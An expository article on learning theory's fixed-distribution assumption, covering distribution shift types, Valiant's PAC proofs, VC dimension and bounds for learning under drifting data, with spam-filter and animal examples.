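# The fixed-distribution assumption in learning theory and what happens when the data source shifts

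## What it means to assume a fixed source of data

Statistical learning theory is the branch of machine learning that studies when a rule inferred from examples will hold for new cases. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) traces the field to Russia in the 1960s and its wide popularity to the 1990s, when the support vector machine became a standard tool for pattern recognition. The field's best-known results guarantee that a model that makes few errors on a large enough sample of past cases will probably make few errors on new ones.

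Learning theory's guarantees assume that past and new cases come from the same source, which the theory models as one unchanging probability distribution. This fixed-distribution assumption, also called stationarity or distribution invariance, often fails in practice. How much of a guarantee then remains depends on which part of the assumption has failed.

### A spam filter and its errors

Let X be an incoming message and Y its label, which is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. An example is a message with its label. A classifier is any rule f that takes a message and returns one of the two labels. To build one, a person labels n messages by hand, and a learning algorithm takes those n examples and returns f.

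A loss function measures how bad each mistake is. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 when the filter mislabels a message and 0 otherwise. It is crude for e-mail because it treats losing a legitimate message and letting spam through as equally bad. In one calculation in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Fawcett assumed that the first mistake is about ten times as bad as the second. The definitions below work with either equal or unequal weights, and the zero-one loss keeps the arithmetic short.

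The empirical risk of a filter is its average loss on the sample. If it mislabels 200 of 10,000 hand-sorted messages, its empirical risk is 2%. The risk is the expected loss over all the messages the source might produce, each weighted by its probability. The owner of the mailbox cares about the risk, but nobody can compute it because nobody knows the distribution.

Risk and empirical risk can differ widely. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a filter that stores every past spam message and trashes a new message only if it matches a stored one. The filter is essentially perfect on its training sample. On new mail it catches only exact repeats, so its risk is close to the proportion of mail that is spam. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf say that a classifier generalizes well when the difference between its risk and its empirical risk is small. By this definition,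 a bad filter can generalize well if it performed about as badly on the sample.

The distribution, called P from here on, covers labels as well as messages. People who sort mail by hand make mistakes and disagree about what counts as spam, so the same message may be spam with probability 0.9 rather than with certainty. Under the zero-one loss, the best possible filter, called the Bayes classifier, discards a message whenever that probability is at least one half. This filter is defined entirely by P, so it may change if P changes.

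### Three conditions inside one phrase

Textbooks usually shorten the assumption to "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, describes the full protocol. The learner receives n examples sampled i.i.d. from an "unknown, but fixed distribution" and returns a rule, which must then work on new cases from the same distribution. This protocol has three conditions: the training examples are independent of one another, they all come from one distribution, and the cases met in deployment come from that distribution too. The fixed-distribution assumption consists of the last two conditions.

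Examples can be dependent even when their source doesn't change. Suppose the 10,000 training messages are really 100 spam and newsletter campaigns of 100 identical copies each. The filter then has about as much information as it would get from 100 independent messages, so its empirical risk is a much noisier estimate of the true risk than it would be with 10,000 independent messages. Seldin warns that with dependent data the empirical risk may approach the true risk at a slower rate than the one given in the theorems, or not at all.

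Still, theorists have found independence easier to give up than identical distribution. In *Statistical Learning Theory*, a set of lecture slides for an MIT course, Rosasco notes that independence can be dropped without much change to the framework, for instance by assuming a mixing process, in which the dependence between two examples fades as they lie further apart in the sequence. Dropping "identically distributed" requires substantially different frameworks, such as sequential prediction and reinforcement learning. He concedes that data are hardly ever i.i.d. but adds that the model has still proved useful.

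Independence and shared distribution are easy to confuse. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf illustrate a failure of independence with drug discovery, where testing a compound is so expensive that chemists label only a few, carefully chosen ones. Hand-picking does break independence, but it also breaks the assumption of a shared distribution, because the labelled compounds do not resemble the large pool on which the model will have to work. Even a better correction for dependence would not fix this mismatch.

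Lecturers sometimes state the deployment condition loosely. Mukund (2020), in *PAC Learning*, tells students that new instances follow "roughly the same distribution" as the training set. That is a fair description of practice, but the standard theorems assume exactly the same distribution and do not quantify how a rough match affects the error.

### Any distribution, but only one at a time

Learning theorists often call their guarantees distribution-free, a term that can misleadingly suggest there are no restrictions on the source of the data. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, explains that the bounds depend only on the class of candidate rules, the loss and the number of examples, not on anything about the distribution. Classical statistics, by contrast, more often assumes that the distribution belongs to a particular family, such as the bell curves, and estimates its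 parameters.

The standard framework allows any distribution but assumes that it stays fixed. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf list "no assumptions on P" and "the distribution P is fixed" as separate features of the framework. In *Foundations of Machine Learning*, Mohri similarly notes that the model is distribution-free and, right beside this, that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Vapnik, one of the founders of the field, wrote of inputs drawn independently from a "fixed but unknown" distribution, and the labels in his model come from a supervisor whose behaviour is also fixed and unknown.

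Under a distribution-free guarantee, for every distribution P, if the sample comes from P, then with high probability the empirical risk is close to the risk under that same P. The guarantee holds for both a bank's mail and a student's mail, however different the two may be, but it does not cover a filter trained on the bank's mail and used on the student's. A theorem covering that case would have to hold for every P and every deployment distribution Q, and no useful theorem of that form exists without some condition relating Q to P.

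Mailboxes do differ this much. Fawcett cites a survey of research collections in which the share of spam ran from 16.6% to 88.2%.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q, or any change in P while the data are still coming in. The usual classification rests on an identity, which *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) uses to sort the cases. The joint distribution of messages and labels factors in two ways:

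P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

Here P(X) describes which messages arrive, P(Y | X) gives the probability that a given message is spam, P(Y) gives the overall share of spam, and P(X | Y) describes what spam and legitimate mail each look like. The types of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

| Type | What changes | What stays | In the mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Which messages arrive | The label a given message would get | The owner changes jobs and receives mail on new subjects, but would sort any single message as before |
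| Label shift | The share of spam | What spam looks like, and what legitimate mail looks like | Spammers double their output without changing its content |
| Concept shift | The label a given message would get | Possibly nothing; in the pure case, which messages arrive | The owner tires of a newsletter and starts to mark it as spam |

Names for types of shift vary between authors. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) treats "concept shift", "conditional shift" and "concept drift" as the same thing. *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (2017) counts a change in class proportions alone as a "virtual" kind of concept drift.

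Label shift is the easiest kind to quantify. Fawcett reports a month of mail that Kristian Eide logged while evaluating filters, in which the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90%. A hypothetical filter might miss 10% of spam and wrongly trash 1% of legitimate mail. On a day with 32% spam, its risk is 0.32 × 10% + 0.68 × 1%, or about 3.9%. On a day with 90% spam, its risk is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 1%, or 9.1%, even though neither the filter nor either kind of mail has changed.

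The best filter changes as well. Suppose a certain kind of message makes up the same fraction of spam as of legitimate mail. Its content is no evidence either way, so its probability of being spam is just the share of spam that day. The best filter therefore sends it to the inbox on a day when 32% of mail is spam and to the trash on a day when 90% is. This means label shift usually changes P(Y | X) too, and the three types are less distinct than the table suggests.

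Real spam can fit more than one row of the table. Fawcett points out that the content of spam changes along with its volume, so Eide's month is not a pure case of label shift. The type of shift also depends partly on how the filter represents a message. In the "Nigerian money" scam, senders asked for help in moving funds out of a Nigerian bank. Words such as "nigeria" and "assistance" were weak evidence of spam before the scam spread, then strong evidence for a time. For a filter that uses only word counts, this is concept shift, because the same counts now imply a different label. For a person reading the full text, who would have called the message a scam before or after the scam spread, only the mix of incoming mail has changed.

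The type of shift also determines what the owner can detect. A covariate shift shows up in the incoming mail before anyone has labelled it. A pure concept shift doesn't change the distribution of messages, so the owner can detect it only by continuing to have mail labelled. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) says the most common mistake in this area is to name the shift without checking that the supposedly stable part is stable. Calling a change "covariate shift", for example, implies that P(Y | X) hasn't changed, which may be false.

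### Change during collection and change afterwards

The source can also change while the data arrive, as in a time series, or between training and testing. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf mention these cases separately. They observe that the standard framework has no time parameter and assumes no particular order among the training examples.

If the source changes during collection, the sample does not represent any single P. The empirical risk of a given filter then estimates its average risk over the collection period. Suppose the share of spam climbs steadily from 0.32 to 0.9 over the training month. The hypothetical filter above would have an empirical risk of about 6.5%, while its risk on the last day is 9.1%. Collecting more mail throughout the month would only make the estimate of the average more precise. But the sample does contain evidence of the change, and a learner that knows the dates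 can give recent messages more weight.

If the data source changes after training, the training sample contains no evidence of the change. For example, a spam filter trained on mail from January to June has no evidence about December's mail. In the 2002 spam archive that Fawcett analysed, the word "christmas" surged in December. Other terms in that archive recurred all year, and some, like the vocabulary of the Nigerian scam, surged for only a week or so.

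A common way to evaluate a filter hides both problems. If an engineer shuffles a year of mail and sets aside a random tenth for testing, the test messages have the same mixture of months as the training messages. The filter's score on them is an unbiased estimate of its risk on last year's mixture, but the owner will use the filter next year. Spammers also rewrite their messages to get past whatever filters are in use, so the filter itself may cause the source to change.

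### Two brackets

All of this fits into one line of arithmetic. Start from the quantity that matters in deployment, the gap between the risk under Q and the empirical risk that the engineer measured, then add and subtract the risk under P:

risk under Q − empirical risk = (risk under P − empirical risk) + (risk under Q − risk under P)

The first bracketed term is sampling error, which depends on which messages happened to land in the training set. The second is the effect of the shift, which Zhao calls the price of changing distributions. Classical theory, including the theorem that Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of learning made famous, bounds the sampling error. If Q equals P, the shift term is zero and the classical bound is sufficient. If P changed during collection, the same decomposition holds with P defined as the average of the distributions during that period.

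The brackets respond very differently to more data. Suppose an engineer picks the best of 1,000 candidate filters using n independent examples. A standard bound, given by Seldin, says that the probability of any candidate's risk exceeding its empirical risk by ε or more is at most 1,000 · exp(−2nε²). At 95% confidence, ε is about 2.2 percentage points with 10,000 messages and about 0.2 with a million. If the chosen filter is the one with the 10% and 1% error rates, trained at 32% spam and deployed at 90%, its shift bracket is 5.2 points at either sample size. More data from P may lead the algorithm to choose a different filter, whose shift bracket could be larger or smaller, but the shift bracket has no general tendency to shrink towards zero as the data grows.

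The shift bracket can also be negative. When the same filter is trained on 90% spam and deployed on 32% spam, its risk is 5.2 percentage points lower than under P. A shift removes the guarantee but doesn't necessarily raise the error.

For the zero-one loss, the shift bracket can never exceed the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. In the example, that distance is 0.58, the change in the share of spam, so the bound is 58 points, while the actual loss is 5.2 points. The bound will often be this loose for the filter in use because it has to hold for every possible filter. Researchers are still looking for better measures. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) aims to bound the risk under Q by the risk under P plus a measure of the shift, and it allows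 labels to be random, whereas earlier theories, according to the paper, assumed a fixed labelling function.

Without any assumption about how Q relates to P, the problem has no solution, and Zhao gives the short proof. Suppose the training mail is all in English, a fifth of the deployment mail is in Danish, and two owners agree about every English message but disagree about every Danish one. Their training samples are indistinguishable, so the algorithm has no basis for giving them different filters. Whenever the filter is right about a Danish message for one owner, it is wrong for the other, so for at least one of them it misfiles half or more of the Danish mail, which is at least a tenth of all the mail that arrives. More English training mail would not help, because the owner needs either some labelled Danish messages or a good reason to believe that the same features mark spam in both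 languages.

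## Why Valiant's 1984 theory needed a fixed source

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, wanted a mathematical model of learning as precise as existing models of calculation. In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), he counted a program as learned if a machine acquired it by any means other than explicit programming. He looked for classes of rules that were rich enough to be useful for general knowledge and that a machine could provably learn in a feasible number of steps. In computer science, "feasible" usually means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

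In Valiant's model, the learner gets its data from a routine called EXAMPLES. Each call returns one case in which the rule being learned holds, such as an elephant if the learner has to recognise elephants. Some kinds of elephant turn up more often than others, and Valiant described these frequencies with a distribution D, which could be any distribution. Some of his algorithms can also call ORACLE, a routine that reports whether the rule holds for a case the learner chooses.

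A class of rules is learnable in Valiant's sense if one algorithm succeeds for every rule in the class and every D. The algorithm must finish in feasible time and, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, return a rule that never labels a negative case positive. The positive cases that this rule misses must have a total probability of at most 1/h under D. With h = 100, the learner has at least a 99% chance of finding a rule that misses at most 1% of elephants. The fixed-distribution assumption enters because the same D generates the examples and determines how much each mistake counts.

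### Marbles in an urn

Valiant explained the statistics with an urn that holds a very large number of marbles of S types, in unknown proportions. Someone draws marbles at random until the types seen account for all but a fraction 1/h of the marbles in the urn. He proved that 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough, with probability above 1 − 1/h, whatever the proportions are. For five types and h = 100, that is about 1,921 draws.

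A draw is a success if it turns up a new type. Suppose that after all 1,921 draws the unseen types still make up at least 1% of the urn. The list of seen types only grows, so the unseen types made up at least 1% of the urn at every earlier draw too. Each draw therefore had at least a 1% chance of success. But at least one type is still missing, so there were fewer than five successes. The bad outcome therefore requires fewer than five successes in 1,921 draws that should produce at least 19 on average.

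The Chernoff bound, a standard inequality, limits how often a count falls that far below its expected value. With 2h(S + ln h) draws and a success rate of 1/h, the expected number of successes is μ = 2(S + ln h), and the bound gives

probability of S or fewer successes ≤ exp(S − μ) · (μ/S)^S

Substituting for μ turns the right-hand side into exp(−S − 2 ln h) · 2^S · (1 + ln h/S)^S. The last factor is at most h, because (1 + x/S)^S never exceeds exp(x). The right-hand side is therefore at most (2/2.718)^S · (1/h), which is less than 1/h. For five types and h = 100, this bound is about 0.2%, so 1,921 draws are more than enough.

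The argument fails if the contents of the urn change. Suppose someone adds the fifth type only after draw 1,900, and it then makes up 10% of the marbles. Only the remaining 21 draws can find it, and they all miss it with probability 0.9^21, or about 11%. If the urn had stayed the same, the chance of overlooking even a hundredth of it would, by the theorem, have been less than 1%.

Valiant then replaced marbles with the parts of a logical rule. One of his algorithms starts from a list of every condition that the rule might contain, so the initial rule rejects everything. Whenever EXAMPLES returns a case that violates a condition, the algorithm deletes that condition. A call that leads to a deletion counts as a success, and the number of conditions on the initial list corresponds to S. His proof tracks the total probability, under D, of the positive cases that the current rule rejects. Deletions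 never raise this total, so if it is above 1/h at the end, it was above 1/h at every earlier call. That inference fails if D changes, because the total could then rise even if the rule stayed the same.

### The proof for a finite class of rules

Researchers now call Valiant's framework probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives the modern definition, in which the learner receives both positive and negative examples from a single distribution P. Inputs are drawn independently from P, and a target rule from a known class labels each one. An algorithm PAC-learns the class if, for every P, every target in the class and any e and δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ it returns a rule whose risk under P is at most e. The number of examples may depend on e, δ and the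 class, but not on P.

"Probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to e. Kearns, Li and colleagues illustrate both in *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning* with a learner that has to tell lions from other animals by yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the animal is large or has claws. The learner uses the deletion method, which starts with every possible condition and removes any that a lion in the sample fails to meet. If very small lions exist but none is in the sample, the rule will wrongly require a lion to be large. This causes few errors, because such lions are also rare in later use, and e allows for those errors. By bad luck, every lion in the sample might also be able to walk on two legs. The rule would then be badly wrong, and δ limits the probability of drawing such a sample.

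Suppose there are ten attributes and the target is a conjunction, a rule that joins conditions by "and", such as "is a mammal and is large and has claws and has four legs". A conjunction can require an attribute, forbid it or ignore it, so the class H contains 3^10 = 59,049 rules. Consider any algorithm that returns a rule from H with no mistakes on the sample. At least one such rule exists, because the target itself is in H. Call a rule bad if its risk under P is above e. The proof bounds the probability that any bad rule survives m examples without a mistake:

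1. A given bad rule labels one random example correctly with probability less than 1 − e.
2. It labels all m examples correctly with probability less than (1 − e)^m.
3. H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that at least one of them survives is at most |H| · (1 − e)^m. This step adds up the separate probabilities, which can only overstate the total.
4. Since 1 − e is never more than exp(−e), this is at most |H| · exp(−em).
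5. That quantity is at most δ whenever m ≥ (1/e)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

If no bad rule survives, the algorithm must return a good one. For e = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the two logarithms are about 10.99 and 4.61, and their sum divided by 0.05 is 311.8, so 312 examples suffice. A given bad rule survives 312 examples with probability about one in nine million. Multiplying that by 59,049 rules gives about 0.7%, which is below the 1% that δ allows.

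The urn is a special case in which each rule is a list of marble types. With five types, there are 2^5 = 32 possible lists. For e = δ = 0.01, the formula gives 808 draws, less than half of Valiant's figure.

### Which step uses which condition

Independence justifies the multiplication in step 2. If the 312 examples were 26 animals, each recorded twelve times, a bad rule with a risk just above 5% would survive with probability close to 0.95^26, or about 26%. The bound after step 3 would then be far above 1 and therefore useless.

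Steps 1 and 2 also use a single P for all the examples, but the proof doesn't require it. Suppose the draws are independent and the same target rule labels all of them, but example i comes from its own distribution Pᵢ. A rule with risk eᵢ under Pᵢ labels all m examples correctly with probability (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₘ). For a given average risk, this product is largest when all the factors are equal. So a rule whose average risk is above e still labels every example correctly with probability less than (1 − e)^m, and the remaining steps need no change. The conclusion now bounds the rule's risk under the average of the m distributions.

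For example, suppose 156 of the animals come from a zoo and 156 from the savannah, and a rule misclassifies 10% of zoo animals but no savannah animals. Its average risk is 5%. The probability that it classifies all 312 animals correctly is 0.9^156, or about 7 in 100 million, compared with 11 in 100 million for a rule whose risk is 5% in both places, so a bad rule is slightly easier to catch when its risk is uneven.

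This result limits only the average risk, so a rule can still do badly on one of the distributions being averaged. If a learner collects 26 examples in each month of a year, December contributes a twelfth of the average distribution. A rule with an average risk of 5% could make all its mistakes in December, when its risk would be 60%. The argument also fails if the labelling rule changes during the year, because H may then contain no rule that fits the whole sample.

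None of the five steps involves deployment. An engineer needs Q to equal P only at the end, when applying the conclusion to new cases. As with the spam filter, the total variation distance g between P and Q limits the effect of a shift. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, the inputs that the returned rule gets wrong have total probability at most e under P. If the labelling rule stays the same, those inputs have probability at most e + g under Q, which bounds the risk there. If e is 5% and g is 3%, the bound rises from 5% to 8%. If the labels change too, the same bound holds with g measured between the distributions of labelled examples.

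Closeness can also mean that no event is more than K times as probable under Q as under P. The risk under Q is then at most K · e, and more data can make this bound as small as the engineer likes. For December, K = 12. To keep the December risk to at most 5%, the engineer can aim for an average risk of about 0.42%, which takes about twelve times as many examples. No finite K exists if Q produces inputs that P never does.

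### Two worlds with the same sample

In the spam example, P never produces Danish mail, and two owners with identical training samples needed different filters for it. The same argument shows how close e + g comes to the best possible guarantee. Kearns and colleagues remark that among circus animals, "has claws" alone might be enough to pick out the lions. If a learner trains only in a circus where this is true, the short rule "has claws" and the long rule "is a mammal and is large and has claws and has four legs" agree on every animal that P can produce.

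In one possible world the short rule assigns the labels, and in another the long rule does. In deployment, eagles and house cats, which have claws but do not satisfy the long rule, replace a fraction g of the circus animals. As with the Danish messages, any answer about an eagle or a house cat is wrong in one of the two worlds, so the risk is at least g/2 in at least one of them.

The total variation distance between P and Q in this example is exactly g. No algorithm can guarantee a risk below g/2 here, and the proof for a finite class guarantees a risk of at most e + g. With plenty of data, e is small, so this simple bound is at most about twice the best possible guarantee. If a fifth of the animals are new, for instance, the best possible guarantee is at least 10% and at most 20% plus e.

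Choosing a simpler class would not help much, because both rules are already among the 59,049 conjunctions. The class is small enough that 312 examples suffice under P, but rules in it can still disagree outside the circus. A learner given unlabelled animals from Q would find out that eagles exist, but not which rule labels them correctly.

### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

The finite-class proof relies on the number of rules being finite, so it doesn't cover a class with adjustable numerical thresholds, which contains infinitely many. Before Valiant's paper, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) had already worked out, in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, when a single sample gives good estimates of the probabilities of a whole family of events at once. In learning, each event is "this rule makes a mistake", its relative frequency in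 the sample is the rule's empirical risk, and its probability is the rule's risk. If all the estimates are good, a learner can safely choose the rule with the fewest mistakes on the sample, even when no rule in the class is perfect.

For a sample of size n, they proved that the probability that at least one estimate is off by more than t is at most 4 · G(2n) · exp(−t²n/8), provided n is at least 2/t². The growth function G(r) is the largest number of different subsets that the family can pick out of r points. They showed that G(r) either equals 2^r for every r or grows no faster than a fixed power of r. In the second case, the exponential factor eventually shrinks faster than G(2n) grows, so the estimates become reliable as n increases, however many events the family contains.

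Their proof compares the sample with an imagined second sample of the same size. They pool the two and shuffle the pool, then count how often a random split puts too many of the mistakes in one half. Shuffling leaves the probabilities unchanged because every draw in the pool comes from the same distribution. For independent draws from different sources, a weaker symmetry is enough. The proof pairs each draw with an imagined second draw from the same source and swaps draws only within pairs. The estimates then converge to risks under the average of the sources, just as in the finite case.

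In 1989, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues connected this work to Valiant's model in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*. The VC dimension d of a class is the size of the largest set of points that its rules can label in every possible way. Blumer and colleagues proved that, setting aside limits on computing time, a class is learnable for every P if and only if d is finite. When d is finite, any learner that returns a rule from the class consistent with the sample needs at most the larger of (4/e) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/e) log₂(13/e) examples.

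They illustrate learning from an infinite class with the concept of a man of "medium build", defined as weighing between 150 and 185 pounds and standing between 5 feet 4 inches and 6 feet tall. Plotted by weight and height, the concept is a rectangle. The learner returns the smallest rectangle that contains all the medium-build men in its sample, so it can err only by drawing the edges too far in. The proof places a thin strip inside each edge of the true rectangle, wide enough to have a probability of at least e/4 under P. If every strip contains at least one man from the sample, the learner's error is at most e. A given strip contains none of the m men sampled with probability at most (1 − e/4)^m, so (4/e) ln(4/δ) examples are enough to keep the probability that any of the four strips is empty below δ. With e = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is 480 men. The general formula, with d = 4 for rectangles,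 gives about 5,100 because it has to hold for every class with that dimension.

The widths of the strips depend on P. If few men in the training population are close to six feet tall, the learner's rectangle may stop well short of the true upper edge and still have almost no added risk. The same rectangle could misclassify a large share of the men in a taller population. A finite VC dimension does not prevent this, because it limits how the rules can vary on a sample, not how Q relates to P.

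### Why theorists accepted the condition

Theorists accepted a fixed source partly because the alternatives of the time looked worse, and Kearns and colleagues describe two of these. In E. M. Gold's earlier model, a learner could revise its guess any number of times and only had to settle on a correct rule eventually, without any indication that it had done so. Algorithms in that tradition typically took too long to be practical. Statistical pattern recognition did produce approximate rules, but many of its techniques assumed a particular distribution of inputs, which real data might not follow. Valiant's model, as Kearns and colleagues put it, assumes nothing about the distribution of inputs "except that it is time-invariant".

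Computer scientist Ernest Davis, who reviewed Valiant's later book for SIAM News (2013), explained why this single condition could replace all the others. He imagined someone learning what a mammal is from a source that produces egg-laying mammals (platypuses and echidnas) 99.9% of the time. The learner would probably conclude that mammals must lay eggs. This is absurd for most purposes but approximately correct under that source, because nearly every mammal the learner will meet lays eggs. Even a very unusual distribution does no harm if it also determines how much each mistake counts.

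The condition also matched what practitioners did. Servedio notes that learning from one distribution and measuring accuracy on the same one corresponds to the now standard train-and-test procedure, in which an engineer holds back part of the data for evaluation. A more basic reason, he adds, is that experience may be useful only in an environment similar or identical to the one where the learner gained it. An animal that has learned which savannah plants are good to eat may find this knowledge useless in a rain forest.

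The e + g bound extends the PAC guarantee from identical environments to similar ones. To use it, an engineer has to know g or an upper limit on it, and a training sample from P contains no information about either.

Valiant treated the restriction as part of what it means to learn a concept. At the end of the 1984 paper, he wrote that teacher and learner need to agree only on an overwhelming fraction of "natural inputs", and that their behaviour on unnatural inputs is irrelevant. He suggested that thought experiments about unnatural situations may be meaningless. This position is consistent, but it depends on the set of natural inputs staying the same. If a learner trained in the circus later has to classify an eagle, an input that was unnatural during training has become natural.

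In *Probably Approximately Correct*, Valiant (2013) wrote that induction is not logically fail-safe, and that if the world suddenly changes, nobody should expect or require good generalization into the future. He later called the condition that the source stays fixed the invariance assumption. The two-worlds argument supports him about sudden and unrestricted change, but it doesn't settle how much a learner can still achieve when the change is small or gradual, or when its form is partly known.

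Researchers began working on that question long before the book appeared. In *Investigating the Distribution Assumptions in the Pac Learning Model*, Bartlett and Williamson (1991) separated two assumptions in Valiant's model and objected to both. They considered it too strict to require success under every possible distribution, and proposed requiring it only under distributions that meet a criterion of "reasonableness", with a parameter that sets its strictness. Under this weaker requirement, they bounded the time that the perceptron, an early learning algorithm, takes to learn any rule that divides the inputs by a flat boundary.

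They also argued that the condition that Q equals P, which they called the distribution-invariance assumption, is unrealistic, and they gave bounds on the number of examples a learner needs when the two distributions differ. Together, their proposals assume more than Valiant did about what the distributions look like and less about whether they stay the same. A year later, in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, Bartlett (1992) let the source change while the examples were still arriving and derived limits on how fast it may change before learning fails.

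## How much drift a learner can track

Many data sources change slowly. A mailbox owner's interest in newsletters fades over months, and the machines on an assembly line slip out of alignment a little each day. Around 1990, several learning theorists began to work out how fast a source could change before a learner lost track of it. Their answers depend on the drift rate, written Δ, which is the most the source may change from one example to the next.

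### Rip van Winkle's problem

Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, took their example from the story of Rip van Winkle, who slept for twenty years and woke to find that the world had changed. They asked how well he would manage if he woke for one day every week, month or year instead. Each day he is awake, Rip considers one randomly chosen course of action and guesses whether it is appropriate. He learns the right answer just before he goes back to sleep.

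The formal model describes concept shift. The inputs always come from the same distribution P, and only the labelling rule (the target) changes. Every target belongs to a known class of VC dimension d, and two successive targets may disagree only on inputs whose total probability under P is at most Δ. An adversary chooses P and the whole sequence of targets before anyone draws an example. The learner succeeds if, after some initial period, its probability of a mistake on each new example is at most e. Without the limit Δ, the adversary could choose each target by a coin toss, labelling every input yes or every input no, and no learner could expect to be right more than half the time.

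The algorithm keeps the most recent m examples, finds the rule in the class that disagrees with the fewest of them, and uses that rule to predict the next label.

Throwing away old data helps because labels go out of date. An example from k steps ago has the label that the target gave it then, and the current target would label it differently with probability up to kΔ. If Δ is 0.00001, a label from 100 steps ago is wrong today with probability at most 0.1%, but for a label from 20,000 steps ago the probability can reach 20%. Outdated labels count against the current target and in favour of an older one, so if the window is too long, the learner may choose an obsolete rule.

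The examples in the window are about m/2 steps old on average, so the expected share of outdated labels is at most about mΔ/2, and this share has to stay well below e. The window also has to be long enough to expose every rule with a risk above e, which takes a number of examples of order (d/e) ln(1/e). Together, these requirements allow a drift rate of order e²/(d ln(1/e)), which is Helmbold and Long's main result. With d = 10, e = 5% and constants ignored, the target can change on about one input in 12,000 between examples. Halving the error to 2.5% requires a drift about five times slower.

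Because some labels in the window are outdated, the class may contain no rule that fits them all, so the usual argument about rules with no mistakes on the sample doesn't apply. Estimating the risk of every rule by uniform convergence would work, but it would reduce the tolerable drift by a further factor of e. Helmbold and Long instead kept the window short by using a result of Blumer and colleagues on rules that fit nearly all of a sample. It bounds the probability that any rule with a risk above e agrees with all but a fraction e/2 of the examples, and it needs only a constant factor more examples than the version for perfect agreement.

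Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be impractically slow. Helmbold and Long gave a faster method for classes in which a computer can quickly find a rule that fits a clean sample. It repeatedly draws small random subsamples from the window, fits a rule to each, and keeps the rule that does best on the whole window. Repeated draws give it a chance of getting a subsample with no outdated labels. The drift rate it is guaranteed to tolerate is lower by another factor of d, at order e²/(d² ln(1/e)).

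An engineer can use the same results to decide how often to inspect a drifting process. Inspecting an item may be expensive or destroy it, so a factory tests only some of its output. If the machines drift at a steady rate, testing four times as often cuts the drift between tests to a quarter and, ignoring logarithmic factors, halves the error.

### Water trucks and a turning semicircle

To find out whether a cleverer algorithm could tolerate much more drift, Helmbold and Long imagined a truck driving down a dusty road. The truck is equally likely to be spraying water or empty. Every minute, someone picks a random point on the road, and the learner has to predict whether it is wet before looking. Points ahead of the truck are dry. The learner can only guess at the first point behind the truck, but after seeing it, the learner knows whether the truck is spraying and makes no more mistakes.

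With d roads and d independent trucks, the learner has to make up to d such guesses. Suppose the trucks together pass a fraction Δ of the total road length between one draw and the next. After t draws, the next point lies behind a truck with probability tΔ. The probability that no earlier draw has revealed whether that truck is spraying is about exp(−t²Δ/(2d)). At t = √(d/Δ), these two probabilities are √(dΔ) and about 0.61, and half of the resulting guesses are wrong. The risk at that moment is therefore at least about 0.3·√(dΔ) for any algorithm, however much computing power it has. To keep the risk below e, Δ must be at most about 11e²/d.

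Helmbold and Long's full proof has a larger constant but the same form. It covers halfspaces (rules that divide the inputs by a flat boundary) and hyperrectangles (boxes in any number of dimensions), two standard classes for which no algorithm can tolerate a drift rate of more than order e²/d. The simple window is therefore within a factor of order ln(1/e) of the best possible for these classes.

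Because of the square root in this calculation, small drifts cause surprisingly large errors. *Learning Time-varying Concepts*, by Kuh, Petsche and Rivest, gives a smaller example in which the target is a semicircle that turns slowly around a circle. The learner keeps its guess until it makes a mistake, then learns exactly where the semicircle is. If the semicircle always turns in the same direction between mistakes, the mistake rate is about √(2Δ/π). For Δ = 0.0001 this is 0.8%, or 80 times the drift rate. If the semicircle turns in a random direction at each step, the moves partly cancel, and the mistake rate drops to order Δ^(2/3).

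### When the whole source drifts

In Rip's problem the inputs keep their distribution. Bartlett started from the opposite case, with a fixed target and a drifting input distribution, where Δ now limits the total variation distance between successive distributions. His bound on the error falls in proportion to d/t over the first t examples and then settles at order d^(2/3)·Δ^(1/2). Barve and Long (1996), in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, later showed that a drift rate of order e²/(d ln(1/e)) is slow enough for any algorithm that returns a rule consistent with its examples. This matches the rate for a moving target, but for a different reason, since old labels stay correct while old inputs become less representative.

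Bartlett also considered the general case, in which inputs and labels drift together and the labels may be partly random. A perfect rule may no longer exist, so error here means the learner's risk minus the risk of the best rule in the class, both under the current distribution.

The best window length follows from adding two errors. With m examples and noisy labels, the sampling error is of order √(d/m). Staleness adds an error of up to about mΔ. The examples are m/2 steps old on average, so a rule's average risk over the window can differ from its current risk by about mΔ/2, and this can flatter the chosen rule while penalising the best one. Ignoring constants in the sampling error, the total is

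error ≈ √(d/m) + mΔ

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives Δ = √d / (2·m^(3/2)), so the best window is

m = (√d / (2Δ))^(2/3)

At this length the sampling error is twice the staleness, and their sum is about 1.9·(dΔ)^(1/3). A learner can therefore reach an error of e only if the drift rate is of order e³/d or less.

For d = 10 and Δ = 0.000001, the best window holds about 13,600 examples and the error is about 0.04, or four percentage points.

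| Window (examples) | Sampling error | Staleness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 13,600 | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.041 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.110 |

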